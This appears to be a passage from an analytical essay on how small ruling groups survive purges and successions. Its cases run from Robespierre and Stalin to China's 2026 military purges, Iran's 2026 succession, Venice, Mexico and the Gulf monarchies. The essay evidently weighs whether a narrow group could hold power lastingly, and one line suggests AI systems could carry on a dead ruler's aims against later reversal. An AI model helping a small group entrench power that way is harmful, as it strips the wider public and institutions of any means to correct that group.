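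Rulers also protect themselves by building rival forces, recruiting by tribe or family, and limiting what any commander can do alone. These measures make a coup harder to organise, but many of them also make it harder to fight a war. Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone went especially far after a coup attempt nearly succeeded in 1971. He brought in 200 to 300 soldiers from neighbouring Guinea to guard him and paid his own troops to accept disarmament. This left his army close to useless as a fighting force, but Stevens remained in office until he retired in 1985.

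A ruler who faces a serious foreign enemy can't go that far without risking defeat. During Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, Saddam Hussein at first kept tight political control over his commanders. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave them more freedom and better training, and in 1988 Iraq took the peninsula back. Iran was exhausted by then and Iraq used chemical weapons, so looser control was only part of the reason. Not all rulers stop purging in wartime. In Sudduth's data, the odds of a purge were nearly twice as high in years of war with another state.

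### Robespierre and the deputies he didn't name

From September 1793, the 12 men of the Committee of Public Safety governed revolutionary France. They answered to the Convention, an elected assembly that renewed their powers every month. Over the next year or so, during the Terror, courts across the country sentenced about 17,000 people to death. Many others died in prison or without a trial.

The revolutionaries also killed each other. Leaders of the moderate Girondins were guillotined in October 1793, the radicals around Jacques Hébert in March 1794, and Georges Danton and his friends in April. Hérault de Séchelles, who was executed with Danton, was a member of the Committee of Public Safety.

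On June 10, 1794, a new law in France took away defendants' right to counsel and left juries to choose between acquittal and death. Deputies feared that it would also let the Committee of Public Safety put them on trial without the National Convention's consent. The revolutionary court in Paris sent nearly 1,400 people to the guillotine in the seven weeks after the law passed, compared with about 1,250 in the 14 months before it.

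On July 26, Maximilien Robespierre, the Committee's best-known member, told the Convention that there were conspirators among its members and on the governing committees, but he refused to say who most of them were. If he had named five men, the other deputies could have felt safe and let the five die. Because he didn't, hundreds of people had to wonder whether he meant them.

Some rough arithmetic shows why Robespierre's vague threat was such a mistake. If a group of deputies large enough to bring him down tried and failed, all of them would die. If they thought they had a 60% chance of success, acting would be safer than waiting only for those who put their own chance of being on the list above 40%. Few would have been that frightened. But if they thought everyone else was frightened too, and so raised their estimate of success to 95%, acting would be safer for anyone who put their chance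 of being on the list above 5%. The vague threat made each deputy more afraid and also gave him reason to expect help.

Several deputies, including Joseph Fouché and Jean-Lambert Tallien, already thought they were on the list and had been lobbying the others against Robespierre. Two of his colleagues on the Committee had also fallen out with him. On July 27 the deputies shouted him down and voted to arrest him. He and 21 supporters were executed the next day, and about 80 more were executed over the following two days.

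The Terror in France is the sceptic's strongest example. A small group killed its rivals, then some of its own members, until the survivors struck first to save themselves. The Committee of Public Safety soon lost most of its power, but the National Convention, which had voted for the Terror, governed for another 15 months.

The purges also did not make France lose the war. The revolutionaries executed General Custine after a run of defeats, and General Houchard for not pursuing the enemy after a victory. Even so, a month before Robespierre fell, the French army won the battle of Fleurus and opened the way into Belgium. Mass conscription had given France enormous armies, and younger officers rose quickly to lead them.

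### Stalin's Terror and the defeats of 1941

Robespierre needed a majority among frightened deputies, whereas Stalin needed only the political police, whose chiefs he could replace. He dismissed Genrikh Yagoda in 1936 and Nikolai Yezhov in 1938, and had both shot. Soviet records show about 680,000 death sentences for political offences in 1937 and 1938. Members of the Soviet elite had at least as much to fear as the French deputies, but they couldn't safely discuss it, and no assembly was free to vote Stalin out.

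The army was the one institution that might have removed Stalin by force. In June 1937, a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders on false charges of treason. By early 1939, the state had killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and 13 of the 15 army commanders ranked below them.

Stalin remained in power for another 14 years, until he died in March 1953. His position survived even the German invasion of June 1941. About a week after the invasion began, he withdrew to his country house. According to the memoirs of Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Politburo, a group of colleagues drove out to see him, and Stalin looked as if he expected them to arrest him, but they asked him to lead a new war cabinet.

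German forces invaded the Soviet Union in the summer of 1941 and took more than two million prisoners by the end of the year. In his secret speech of 1956, Khrushchev blamed these losses partly on Stalin's purge of experienced commanders. Khrushchev had an interest in blaming Stalin, because he had taken part in the Terror himself, but many historians have agreed with him.

The historian Roger Reese has questioned how much the purge can explain. Older accounts claimed that it removed a quarter to a half of all officers. Reese found that the army dismissed about 34,000 in 1937 and 1938 but had taken back more than 11,000 of them by 1940. He put the permanent losses at 7.7% of the officer corps in 1937 and 3.7% in 1938. The army also more than tripled in size between 1937 and 1941, so it would have been desperately short of experienced officers even without a purge.

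The Red Army's record before 1941 was mixed. It beat the Japanese at Khalkhin Gol, in Mongolia, in August 1939, but performed terribly against Finland a few months later. Germany had also defeated the French army, which had not been purged, in six weeks in 1940.

Reese's percentages are a useful correction, but they count a lieutenant and a marshal as equal losses. The killing was heaviest in the top ranks, where experience takes longest to replace, and in Tukhachevsky's circle, which had developed the army's ideas about fast armoured warfare. Konstantin Rokossovsky, one of the best Soviet commanders of the war, spent more than two years in prison before his release in 1940. The purge may have killed others of similar ability.

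The survivors of the purge also learned not to argue. Stalin received many warnings of the German attack and refused to believe them, and a general who pressed the point knew what had happened to his predecessors. The purge probably made the defeats of 1941 considerably worse, though the army's rapid expansion and Stalin's own misjudgement might have produced a disaster without it. It is hard to find any evidence that the purge shortened his rule.

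### China's high command in 2025 and 2026

Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, after a period in which its leaders shared power more widely. In 2022, six generals sat with him on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Five have since fallen from power. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his post in 2023, and Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, fell later. He Weidong, a vice chairman, disappeared from public view in March 2025.

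In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, and Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, whose family had long been close to Xi Jinping's. In August the authorities removed both men from the state's version of the commission, which left two active members out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The party leadership decided in September to expel them. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accuses them of forming cliques, being disloyal and taking huge bribes in return for promotions.

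China's top military commission now consists of Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, whose career has been in discipline and personnel rather than combat. Zhang joined the Politburo on October 29, according to *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (ABC News, 2026). *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that he has led the purges.

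The purge goes far below the commission. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authorities officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals between 2022 and February 2026. Another 65 missed meetings they should have attended, possibly because they were under investigation. The political scientist Taylor Fravel calculates that these 101 cases affect about 52% of the 176 most senior positions.

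Xi had promoted many of the purged officers himself. Of the 35 he had made full general or admiral since 2020, 29 had fallen or were possibly under investigation. By August 2026 he had put new full generals in charge of key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

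Analysts disagree about Xi's motives. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, a collection of essays from a Washington think tank, Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a "red herring", because the whole army has long been corrupt. He thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or took slow progress on military goals as a sign of disloyalty. Fravel thinks dissatisfaction with the army's performance was a major factor. John Culver emphasises political control. He thinks the purge will make the army more reliable if there is another crisis like the one in 1989, when senior officers resisted sending troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square.

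The purge fits Sudduth's theory if Xi acted because his generals were too weak to respond, but less well if Zhang had been building a serious challenge. Outsiders can't measure the risk of a coup in Beijing, and the official accusations about cliques don't help much, since a ruler might make them in either case.

They also disagree about what the purge has done to the army. Lin and colleagues point out that in 2024 China began large exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of events there that angered it. In 2025, with several of the responsible commanders gone, it took 19 days to do so in April and 12 in December. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. But routine activity continued, and the number of Chinese military operations in the region rose.

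In the CSIS collection, Bonny Lin argues that vacant posts would make a large campaign against Taiwan incredibly difficult in the near term. Christensen thinks a blockade would still be relatively easy. Joel Wuthnow expects the disruption to pass and suggests that younger, better-educated generals could make the army more dangerous by the 2030s.

Christensen and Wuthnow do not describe Xi as losing power, but they worry that his new generals won't dare to give him bad news. If Zhang Youxia was purged partly because he doubted that the army could meet Xi's goal of being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, his successors have a strong reason to report that it can.

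## Succession after a ruler dies or is removed

A ruler who can protect himself from his partners by purging them will still grow old. Rush, in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, describes a cycle in which a personal dictatorship is stable for a time, goes into crisis over who comes next, and then either settles on someone or falls apart. Rush thinks the prospect of that crisis affects politics long before the crisis begins. A sceptic could therefore accept that a small group might last as long as its founder and still expect it to break up over his replacement.

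### The heir dilemma

A named heir takes over when the ruler dies, so he has a reason to hasten the death, and his position attracts allies who could help him. The political scientist John Herz described this basic difficulty in 1952 and called it the crown prince problem.

A ruler who names no successor is also in danger. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) argue in *Delivering Stability* that most of a ruler's partners would rather keep what they have than risk a fight, but can keep it after his death only if they agree on a successor. If they can't agree, each has to prepare for a struggle, and someone may start it while the ruler is still alive. Partners also have less reason to stay loyal to an ageing ruler if nobody is sure to reward them after he dies, which is the same problem sick leaders face in selectorate theory.

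Tullock's solution was to let the eldest son inherit, because "the son is wise to simply wait for his father to die". An example with invented numbers shows why the heir's age matters. Suppose a ruler of 60 has 15 years to live, his 35-year-old son has 40, and his 55-year-old brother has 20. As heir, the son could expect to rule for 25 years if he waited, but the brother for only five. A successful coup today would give the son 40 years in power or the brother 20, and a failed one would leave either with nothing. If a coup has an even chance of success, it would give the son 20 years on average, so he should wait. It would give the brother ten, which is more than he would get by waiting, so he should strike.

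More generally, if the heir has *L* years left and the ruler has *N*, the heir does better to wait if his chance of a successful coup is below 1 − *N*/*L*. That limit is 62.5% for the son and 25% for the brother.

The son also has to believe that he will still be the heir when his father dies. If he sees a 30% chance that his father will choose someone else, waiting is worth only 17.5 years to him, and the coup becomes the better choice. Two of Mao Zedong's chosen heirs never succeeded him. Liu Shaoqi lost his place during the Cultural Revolution and died in custody in November 1969. The Communist Party had named Lin Biao as Mao's new successor in its constitution that April, but Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing China after an alleged plot.

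This arithmetic doesn't require a family tie, so a ruler could name a young protégé instead. But birth order determines who the eldest son is, so the ruler can't easily switch heirs and the partners have less to argue about.

An heir can also protect the ruler, since the heir would not inherit the throne if someone else seized it. Konrad and Mui's *The Prince--or Better No Prince?* models repeated contests for power in which the heir is the most dangerous single challenger but also hinders the others.

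### Kings, sons and brothers

Medieval Europe is an unusually good test of succession rules because its kingdoms used different ones but were similar in many other ways. Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. The throne went to the king's eldest son under primogeniture and to the king's eldest brother under agnatic seniority. In elective monarchies, a small elite chose the king, usually from the royal family. The researchers counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

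| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects | Brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

Kokkonen and Sundell find that a king under primogeniture was about 63% less likely to be deposed at any given moment than an elected king, after adjusting for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

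Perhaps only kings who were already strong could impose primogeniture, and the risk was lower because of their strength rather than the rule. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell compare periods within the same state, using the 12 states that changed their succession rules. The risk under primogeniture is still about two-thirds lower. But a king might have changed the rule when he was strong, so this comparison doesn't fully answer the objection.

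Kings whose brothers stood to inherit faced the highest risk of being deposed. In the comparison within states, their risk was more than twice that of elected kings, but in the comparison between states, the difference is not statistically significant once the other conditions are included. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age. They also find that kings succeeded by a brother were about four times as likely to have been deposed as kings succeeded by a son. This is weaker evidence, because whoever deposes a king will often keep his son off the throne too.

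The drawback of primogeniture was that it sometimes put children or incompetent people on the throne. In the 11th and 12th centuries, foreign enemies removed more monarchs in states with primogeniture than in other states, but later they removed fewer there. Of the 19 states that used primogeniture throughout, ten still existed at the end of the period, and only one was conquered. All 11 states that kept to election or inheritance by brothers lost their independence, nine of them to invaders.

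Kokkonen and Sundell later wrote a book on the subject with Jørgen Møller, and Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises the book's findings on 27 monarchies. Primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at succession, fewer coups and longer-lived dynasties.

Kokkonen and Sundell's 2014 data have a limitation when applied to a newly established ruling group. The data include a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch survived his first year. This sensibly excludes laws that existed only on paper, but it also excludes laws that failed the first time anyone needed them, which for a new group is when its founder dies.

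### Succession rules in modern dictatorships

Many modern dictators who aren't kings have accepted rules about who would replace them. *Countering Coups* (Frantz and Stein, 2017) finds that such rules protect dictators from coup attempts, even though the rules could also help a dictator's partners remove him. Some members of the elite have a good chance of the top job if they wait, so they have less reason to seize it and are harder for plotters to recruit.

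Anne Meng has studied constitutions that specify who takes over when the leader's post falls vacant. In a paper on succession and government debt, Sharman lists Meng's work among several studies that link designated successors to fewer coups, and cites research that links them to less violence after a vacancy. Lee, in an honours thesis, cites Meng's finding that more than half of leadership transitions in dictatorships between 1946 and 2014 were violent.

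Cause and effect may run in the opposite direction in these results. In a working paper on autocratic successors, Sharman argues that dictators name an heir only when the risk of a coup is already low, because otherwise the heir could use his position to overthrow them. Li, Yu and Zhang (2015) make a similar argument and test it on 169 long-serving dictators between 1875 and 2011. They find that rulers appoint successors when they can still remove them, and that heirs who behave aggressively are less likely to reach office.

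Both accounts could be partly right. A secure ruler may name an heir, who then makes him more secure. But a new ruler most needs protection against his partners in his first years, when making one of them his heir is also riskiest.

Written rules may also matter less than agreement within the ruling group. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution said that the chairman of the Senate should take over. The prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over instead, with the ruling group's support. Good Authority describes the change as "remarkably unremarkable".

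### Moscow after Stalin, Beijing after Mao

Stalin died on March 5, 1953, without an agreed heir. His colleagues divided the main posts immediately. Malenkov became head of government, Beria took charge of a merged police and security ministry, and Khrushchev concentrated on the party's central office. Within ten days, the others made Malenkov give up his post in that office, so that no one would control both the party and the government.

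After Stalin died in March 1953, Lavrentiy Beria worried the other Soviet leaders most, because his ministry held files on all of them and its troops guarded the Kremlin. Khrushchev cautiously approached the others, one at a time, about removing him. On June 26, they denounced Beria at a meeting of the party's top committee, and Marshal Georgy Zhukov and a group of armed officers came in from a nearby room and arrested him. A secret court sentenced him to death in December, and he was executed the same day.

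The survivors went on competing, but they stopped killing each other. Malenkov lost his post as head of government in February 1955. In June 1957, he, Vyacheslav Molotov, Lazar Kaganovich and others had a majority on the top committee to remove Khrushchev as party leader. Khrushchev insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him. Many of its members owed their careers to him, and Zhukov had military aircraft fly them to Moscow. The Central Committee backed Khrushchev and removed Malenkov, Molotov and Kaganovich from the leadership, but all three lived past 85. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov in October 1957.

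Mao died on September 9, 1976. His latest choice of successor, Hua Guofeng, had been prime minister for only five months. Hua's main rivals were the radicals later known as the Gang of Four, who included Mao's widow, Jiang Qing. They had great influence over the press and propaganda but little support in the army.

Hua joined forces with the defence minister, Ye Jianying, and with Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leaders' bodyguards. On October 6, they summoned three of the Gang of Four to a meeting, supposedly about publishing Mao's works. Guards arrested the men as they arrived, while another team arrested Jiang Qing at her home. The arrests came less than a month after Mao's death and met almost no resistance.

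Hua soon lost power to Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice. Deng returned to office in July 1977 and was the most powerful man in China by the end of 1978. Hua lost the premiership in 1980 and the party chairmanship in 1981, but he kept a seat on the Central Committee until 2002.

Both successions support the sceptic's view of how partners behave. In each case, some partners struck first at the rivals they feared most, and the man who at first seemed to be in charge soon lost power to someone else. Yet the Soviet party ruled for another 38 years after Stalin died, and the Chinese party still rules today.

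The Soviet and Chinese Communist parties survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao better than the two rulers' policies did. Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes within three years of his death, and Deng dismantled Mao's collective farms. A ruler who wanted more than his party's survival would have considered this a defeat. AI systems that carried on a dead ruler's aims might prevent such reversals.

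### North Korea's two handovers

Kim Il Sung followed Tullock's advice more closely. He began preparing his son Kim Jong Il in the 1970s and presented him to a party congress in 1980. When Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, his son had been the public heir for almost 14 years, and nobody openly challenged him. The second handover was much more hurried. Kim Jong Un received his first public posts in September 2010, when he was in his twenties, and his father, Kim Jong Il, died in December 2011.

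Research by Jason Brownlee helps explain why North Korea's elite accepted a dynasty while the Soviet and Chinese elites did not. As Kokkonen and Sundell summarise it, hereditary succession is unlikely when the ruling party is older than the ruler's leadership, because the party already has a way to choose leaders. If the ruler came before the party, his partners are more likely to accept his son than to risk what Brownlee calls "a tumultuous free-for-all". The Soviet and Chinese parties existed before Stalin and Mao led them, while Kim Il Sung led North Korea's party almost from its creation. Brownlee's work shows when elites are likely to accept inheritance, but it doesn't establish that inheritance makes a regime last longer.

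Hereditary succession did not end the killing in North Korea either. Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in December 2013. His half-brother, Kim Jong Nam, was killed in 2017 when two women smeared a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. South Korea and the United States blamed the North Korean government. Kim Jong Nam was the eldest son, but their father had passed him over. Under the primogeniture followed by European kings, the eldest son would have inherited, so no older brother would have been left with a grievance and a claim. North Korea's rule was only that the next leader would be a Kim.

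The family handovers prevented an open contest for the top job but left the new ruler's relatives and senior officials in danger. The regime has survived the deaths of two leaders and is now under its third.

### Iran in 2026

Iran's first succession after the 1979 revolution came close to the worst case in Herz's dilemma. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini had an accepted heir, Hussein-Ali Montazeri, but forced him out in March 1989 after Montazeri criticised the mass execution of prisoners. Khomeini died in June without publicly naming another. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, elected Ali Khamenei the next day. *Iran's new leader, still silent, was elevated by the Revolutionary Guards* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that the politician Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani persuaded the assembly by telling its members that Khomeini had whispered Khamenei's name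 on his deathbed.

A US-Israeli air strike killed Khamenei on February 28, 2026. Eight days later, the Assembly announced that his son Mojtaba, aged 56, would succeed him. This was Iran's first hereditary succession since the revolution overthrew the monarchy (Sykes, 2026, *Iran picks Khamenei's son as next supreme leader, Fars says*).

Senior Iranian sources told Hafezi and McDowall the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of the armed forces, had forced the choice through. The Guards expected Mojtaba to be more pliant than his father, and they argued the war left no time for a long debate. Some ayatollahs disliked the idea of inheritance, and their resistance delayed the announcement by several hours. One member of the Assembly said that it had reached its two-thirds quorum and that 85 to 90% of those present had backed Mojtaba. If only the minimum of 59 of the 88 members took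 part, he received between 50 and 53 votes.

After Ali Khamenei died, a group seems to have led Iran at first. Ali Alfoneh, an analyst quoted in RFE/RL's *Iran Sends Message Of 'Defiance' By Picking Mojtaba Khamenei*, expected that the new leader would need years to consolidate power and that an informal council would run the state in the meantime. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, religious and civilian figures was making the decisions. Mojtaba missed his father's main funeral ceremonies that month and sent no written message, according to Hafezi and McDowall's *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026).

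He had still not appeared in public by December, but Azizi (2026) argues in *Tehran Games* that he is consolidating power through written instructions and deputies he chose himself. The most prominent deputy is Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, whom he put in charge of the Supreme National Security Council in August.

Iran's regime has survived for nine months since foreign enemies killed a leader who had ruled for almost 37 years. Its elite quarrelled over the heir but settled on one in just over a week. The war probably helped, because it gave the Guards an argument for speed and made open resistance look like treason. It is much less clear who holds power within the regime. The new leader is unseen and governs through deputies. He might be starting to rule in his own right, or he might be lending his family name to decisions that the Guards make.

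### How often the regime survives

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz conclude in *When Dictators Die* that a ruler's death in office rarely opens the way to political change. They examined all 79 dictators who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime survived through the following year, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, a copy of a university press release. When rulers left in any other way, including through coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, the figure was 43%.

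The gap between 87% and 43% makes a leader's death look less dangerous to the regime than it is. A revolution usually removes the leader and the regime together, so the regime's fall often causes the leader's exit. Dictators who die in office also differ from other dictators, because most have already beaten their rivals and many have built a party or security service that can outlive them.

A better comparison is with years in which the dictator does not die. The median autocratic regime survives 14 years. If the risk were constant, about 5% of regimes would fall in any one year and about 9% in any two. After a dictator's death, about ten of the 79 regimes (13%) fell. A dictator's death may therefore make a regime's collapse somewhat more likely, but with so few cases it is hard to be sure.

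Personalist regimes are the most vulnerable, and they are probably the closest match for a small group dominated by its founder. An expert interviewed in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) says that even these regimes survive about 80% of the time. The article also describes death as the most common way for such rulers to leave power once they have held it for 20 years.

Guinea is one of the exceptions. President Ahmed Sékou Touré died in March 1984 after more than 25 years in power, and the army overthrew his government about a week later, while his colleagues were still deciding who would replace him. The coup's leader, Lansana Conté, ruled until he died in December 2008, and other officers seized power within hours of his death.

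A founder's natural death is a real danger to the people around him, but a poor reason to expect their regime to end. Removal by force is more dangerous for the regime, so a sceptic who expects succession to end it would need to show that the partners will overthrow the founder before he dies. The next ruler may be an easier target. *The rise predicts the fall* (2018) finds that leaders who take office through normal succession are more likely to be ousted than those who showed their strength in taking power, and attributes the difference to how convincingly each kind of rise demonstrates that strength. Unless leadership rotates on a fixed schedule, an heir who inherits peacefully may still have to win a power struggle that his predecessor's partners put off.

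## Oligarchies and collective leaderships that lasted

A fight over the succession is worth the risk when the winner may rule for 30 years. It is less tempting if the winner has to leave after six, or if the losers keep a comfortable place. Several ruling groups with such arrangements lasted for decades, and the nobles of Venice lasted for centuries.

### Venice

Venice's nobles ruled through the Great Council, an assembly that began with 480 members and grew to more than 2,000. After 1297, it became much harder for new families to join. The head of state, the doge, served for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the nobles chose him through a mixture of lotteries and votes. *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge* (Molinari, 2018) describes the process in ten stages.

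| Stage | What happened | People left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lottery among Great Council members aged 30 or over | 30 |
| 2 | A lottery among the 30 | 9 |
| 3 | The 9 elected a new committee, with at least 7 votes for each name | 40 |
| 4 | A lottery among the 40 | 12 |
| 5 | The 12 elected a new committee, with at least 9 votes for each name | 25 |
| 6 | A lottery among the 25 | 9 |
| 7 | The 9 elected a new committee, with at least 7 votes for each name | 45 |
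| 8 | A lottery among the 45 | 11 |
| 9 | The 11 elected the final electors, with at least 9 votes for each name | 41 |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge, with at least 25 votes | 1 |

No committee could include two members of the same family, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him.

The lotteries made bribery difficult, because nobody could tell in advance who the 41 electors would be. The high thresholds protected minorities. At the third stage, for example, any three of the nine could block a name. *Electing the Doge of Venice* (Mowbray and Gollmann, 2007) calculates the effect for 480 voters split into two factions. A minority of 138, or 29%, was more likely than not to reach a stage at which the majority had to bargain with it, whereas it would have had no influence in a simple majority vote. A faction with a veto could have held up the election indefinitely, but no election of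 a doge ever stalled.

The office of doge was also less attractive than it looked. The doge had to pay state expenses out of his own pocket, and strict laws limited what he could do and stopped him from making money from his position.

Venetian doges were usually old. *It's a Doges' Life* finds that they served an average of 10.9 years before 1329 and 6.8 years afterwards, and Merelo thinks the electors deliberately chose men who would not last long. A family that lost one election could expect another chance within a few years, and waiting was safer than a coup. If 20 families had equal odds at each election, each would have a 23% chance of winning at least once in 30 years with a new doge every six years, but only a 10% chance with a new doge every 15.

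Merelo admits that it is hard to say how much this helped keep the peace. The families' chances were also far from equal. The 75 doges elected under these rules shared only 44 surnames, and more than a third came from 13 of the oldest families.

In June 1310, the Venetian noble Bajamonte Tiepolo and his allies tried to seize the doge's palace and failed. Venice set up the Council of Ten to investigate, and it grew into a permanent security committee with secret funds, informers and the power to execute nobles. In 1355, the Ten had Doge Marino Faliero executed for plotting to overthrow the republic he headed. In 1457, they forced Francesco Foscari to abdicate after 34 years as doge.

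The Council of Ten could execute a doge and might have taken over the state, so the Venetians kept changing its members. The Great Council elected the Ten for one year, and History Walks Venice's *Consiglio dei Dieci*, a guide to the council's archives, describes a strict ban on serving again for a year afterward. No two members could be related. Three of them acted as heads for a month at a time, and they could not leave the palace during that month, to prevent anyone from bribing them.

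A member who abused his power would therefore soon be an ordinary noble again, and ten others would have the same power over him. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) calls Venice's constitution self-enforcing for this kind of reason. Enough nobles gained from watching each other that the rules held without an outside authority to enforce them.

### Why regular meetings help

The Ten met at least once a week, so they all heard the same evidence and could act on it together. Boix and Svolik think councils, parties and legislatures help dictatorships survive mainly in this way. In Svolik's account, power-sharing can break down when allies misjudge what the leader is doing, and regular meetings make that less likely.

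Suppose a leader cheats his allies in ten years out of 100. Rumours of cheating spread in eight of those years, but also in 18 of the 90 years when he is honest. Allies who rebelled at every rumour would usually be rebelling against an honest leader. If regular meetings cleared up all but two of the false rumours, eight of the remaining ten would be true. The allies would then rebel less often, and the leader would have better reason to believe that they would rebel if he cheated.

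A council can also help the leader it restrains. Gehlbach and colleagues present a simple version of a model by the economist Roger Myerson, in which a leader faces two crises in a row and needs help from two allies. Some made-up numbers show how it works:

- Helping costs each ally 8 per crisis, and each gains 10 if the leader survives both.
- Helping twice therefore costs 16 for a gain of 10, so the leader has to pay each ally 6 between the crises.
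- Surviving both crises is worth 15 to the leader. He is safe if both allies help, has a 70% chance if one does, and falls if neither does.

If the leader pays both allies, he keeps 15 − 12, or 3. If he secretly pays only one, the unpaid ally deserts him in the second crisis, but he can expect 0.7 × 15 − 6, or 4.5, so he would cheat. The allies can foresee this, so they don't help him in the first crisis, and he falls.

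Now suppose a council lets each ally find out whether the other was paid. If the leader cheats one, the other won't help either, because a 70% chance of gaining 10 isn't worth a cost of 8. The leader would lose everything by cheating, so he pays both. The allies know this, so they help him through both crises.

The council makes no difference if the leader is much stronger. If he had a 90% chance of surviving with one ally, each ally would gain more by helping him in the second crisis, whatever he had done, because 90% of 10 is more than 8. Boix and Svolik also expect institutions to fail once the leader is too strong for his allies to threaten.

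### Mexico and Brazil

The party that became Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, governed from 1929 to 2000. Its presidents dominated Congress, could remove state governors and chose the party's next presidential candidate, who was almost certain to win. But each president could serve only one six-year term.

Mexicans had learned the value of this rule from painful experience. Álvaro Obregón, a former president, had the constitution changed so that he could return to office. He won the 1928 election, but a Catholic militant shot him dead before he could take office. The outgoing president, Plutarco Elías Calles, founded the party the following year, partly to stop the revolution's generals from settling their rivalries by force. He kept directing his successors from behind the scenes until President Lázaro Cárdenas exiled him in 1936. Starting with Cárdenas, 11 presidents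 in a row served exactly six years and left office.

The fixed term gave disappointed politicians a reason to wait, because a new president would soon be handing out thousands of jobs. The party also mattered. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a dictator who personally controls every appointment can't convince his friends that he will keep rewarding them. If he gives a party control over who gets office, ambitious people can safely build their careers in the party instead of joining plots.

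Each president also knew that he would be an ex-president in six years, which gave him a reason to leave his predecessor in peace. This restraint weakened near the end of the PRI's rule. In 1995, Ernesto Zedillo's government arrested the brother of his predecessor, Carlos Salinas, and the former president soon went abroad.

Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the former president's son, broke with the PRI after challenging the way presidents picked their successors, and ran against it in 1988. The PRI won that election after a count that many Mexicans thought was fraudulent. The party held the presidency for 71 years before losing it in an election, and no faction overthrew a president in that time.

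Brazil's generals also relied on fixed terms, but the army played the role that the party played in Mexico. Five generals held the presidency in turn between 1964 and 1985. A reform under the first of them, Humberto Castelo Branco, forced officers to retire after at most 12 years as generals, so no commander could spend decades building a personal following.

Brazil's generals still fought over the presidency. President Castelo Branco didn't want his war minister, Artur da Costa e Silva, to succeed him, but couldn't prevent it. When Costa e Silva had a stroke in 1969, the heads of the three armed services shut out the civilian vice president and ran the country for two months, while senior officers chose General Emílio Médici as the next president. In 1977, President Ernesto Geisel dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, who was campaigning to succeed him. Frota tried to rally the army's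 commanders, but they sided with Geisel.

In each of these disputes, the rest of the officer corps eventually accepted one man, and he later left office. The regime lasted 21 years, far longer than the average military government. It ended after its civilian supporters split over their candidate for the 1985 indirect election and Tancredo Neves, an opposition politician, won.

### The ruling families of the Gulf

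The political scientist Michael Herb argues in *All in the Family* (1999) that the ruling families of Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates held on to power by sharing out government posts among their members. Princes ran the ministries that matter most in a coup, such as defence and the interior, and other relatives took governorships, military commands and lesser posts. The kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya didn't share power with their relatives in this way, and army officers overthrew all three.

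In Afghanistan, the king's relatives held the top posts for decades, but a new constitution in 1964 barred them from serving as ministers. This shut out the king's cousin Mohammed Daoud, a former prime minister, who abolished the monarchy in a coup in 1973.

Gulf ruling families have often removed their own leaders. Senior Saudi princes replaced King Saud with his brother Faisal in 1964, and the emir of Qatar lost his throne to his son in 1995. Herb argues that these quarrels rarely escalate because all the relatives would lose if the family fell from power, and because those who haven't taken sides join whoever looks likely to win in return for a share of the offices.

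Ministries may be worth more than seats on an advisory council. In *Accessing the State*, Meng argues that institutions restrain a ruler only if they give other members of the elite access to the state, which reduces his control over resources and strengthens people who could challenge him. But a prince with his own troops can attack as well as defend himself. The political scientist Paine therefore doubts that sharing power always solves the commitment problem, since it can also make the partners more dangerous.

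A determined ruler can also take the offices back. For decades, different branches of the Saudi family controlled the army, the National Guard and the interior ministry. Mohammed bin Salman became defence minister in 2015, when his father became king. In 2017 he replaced his cousin as crown prince, and the authorities dismissed and detained the prince who commanded the National Guard. Most of the power-sharing between the branches ended, though the monarchy survived.

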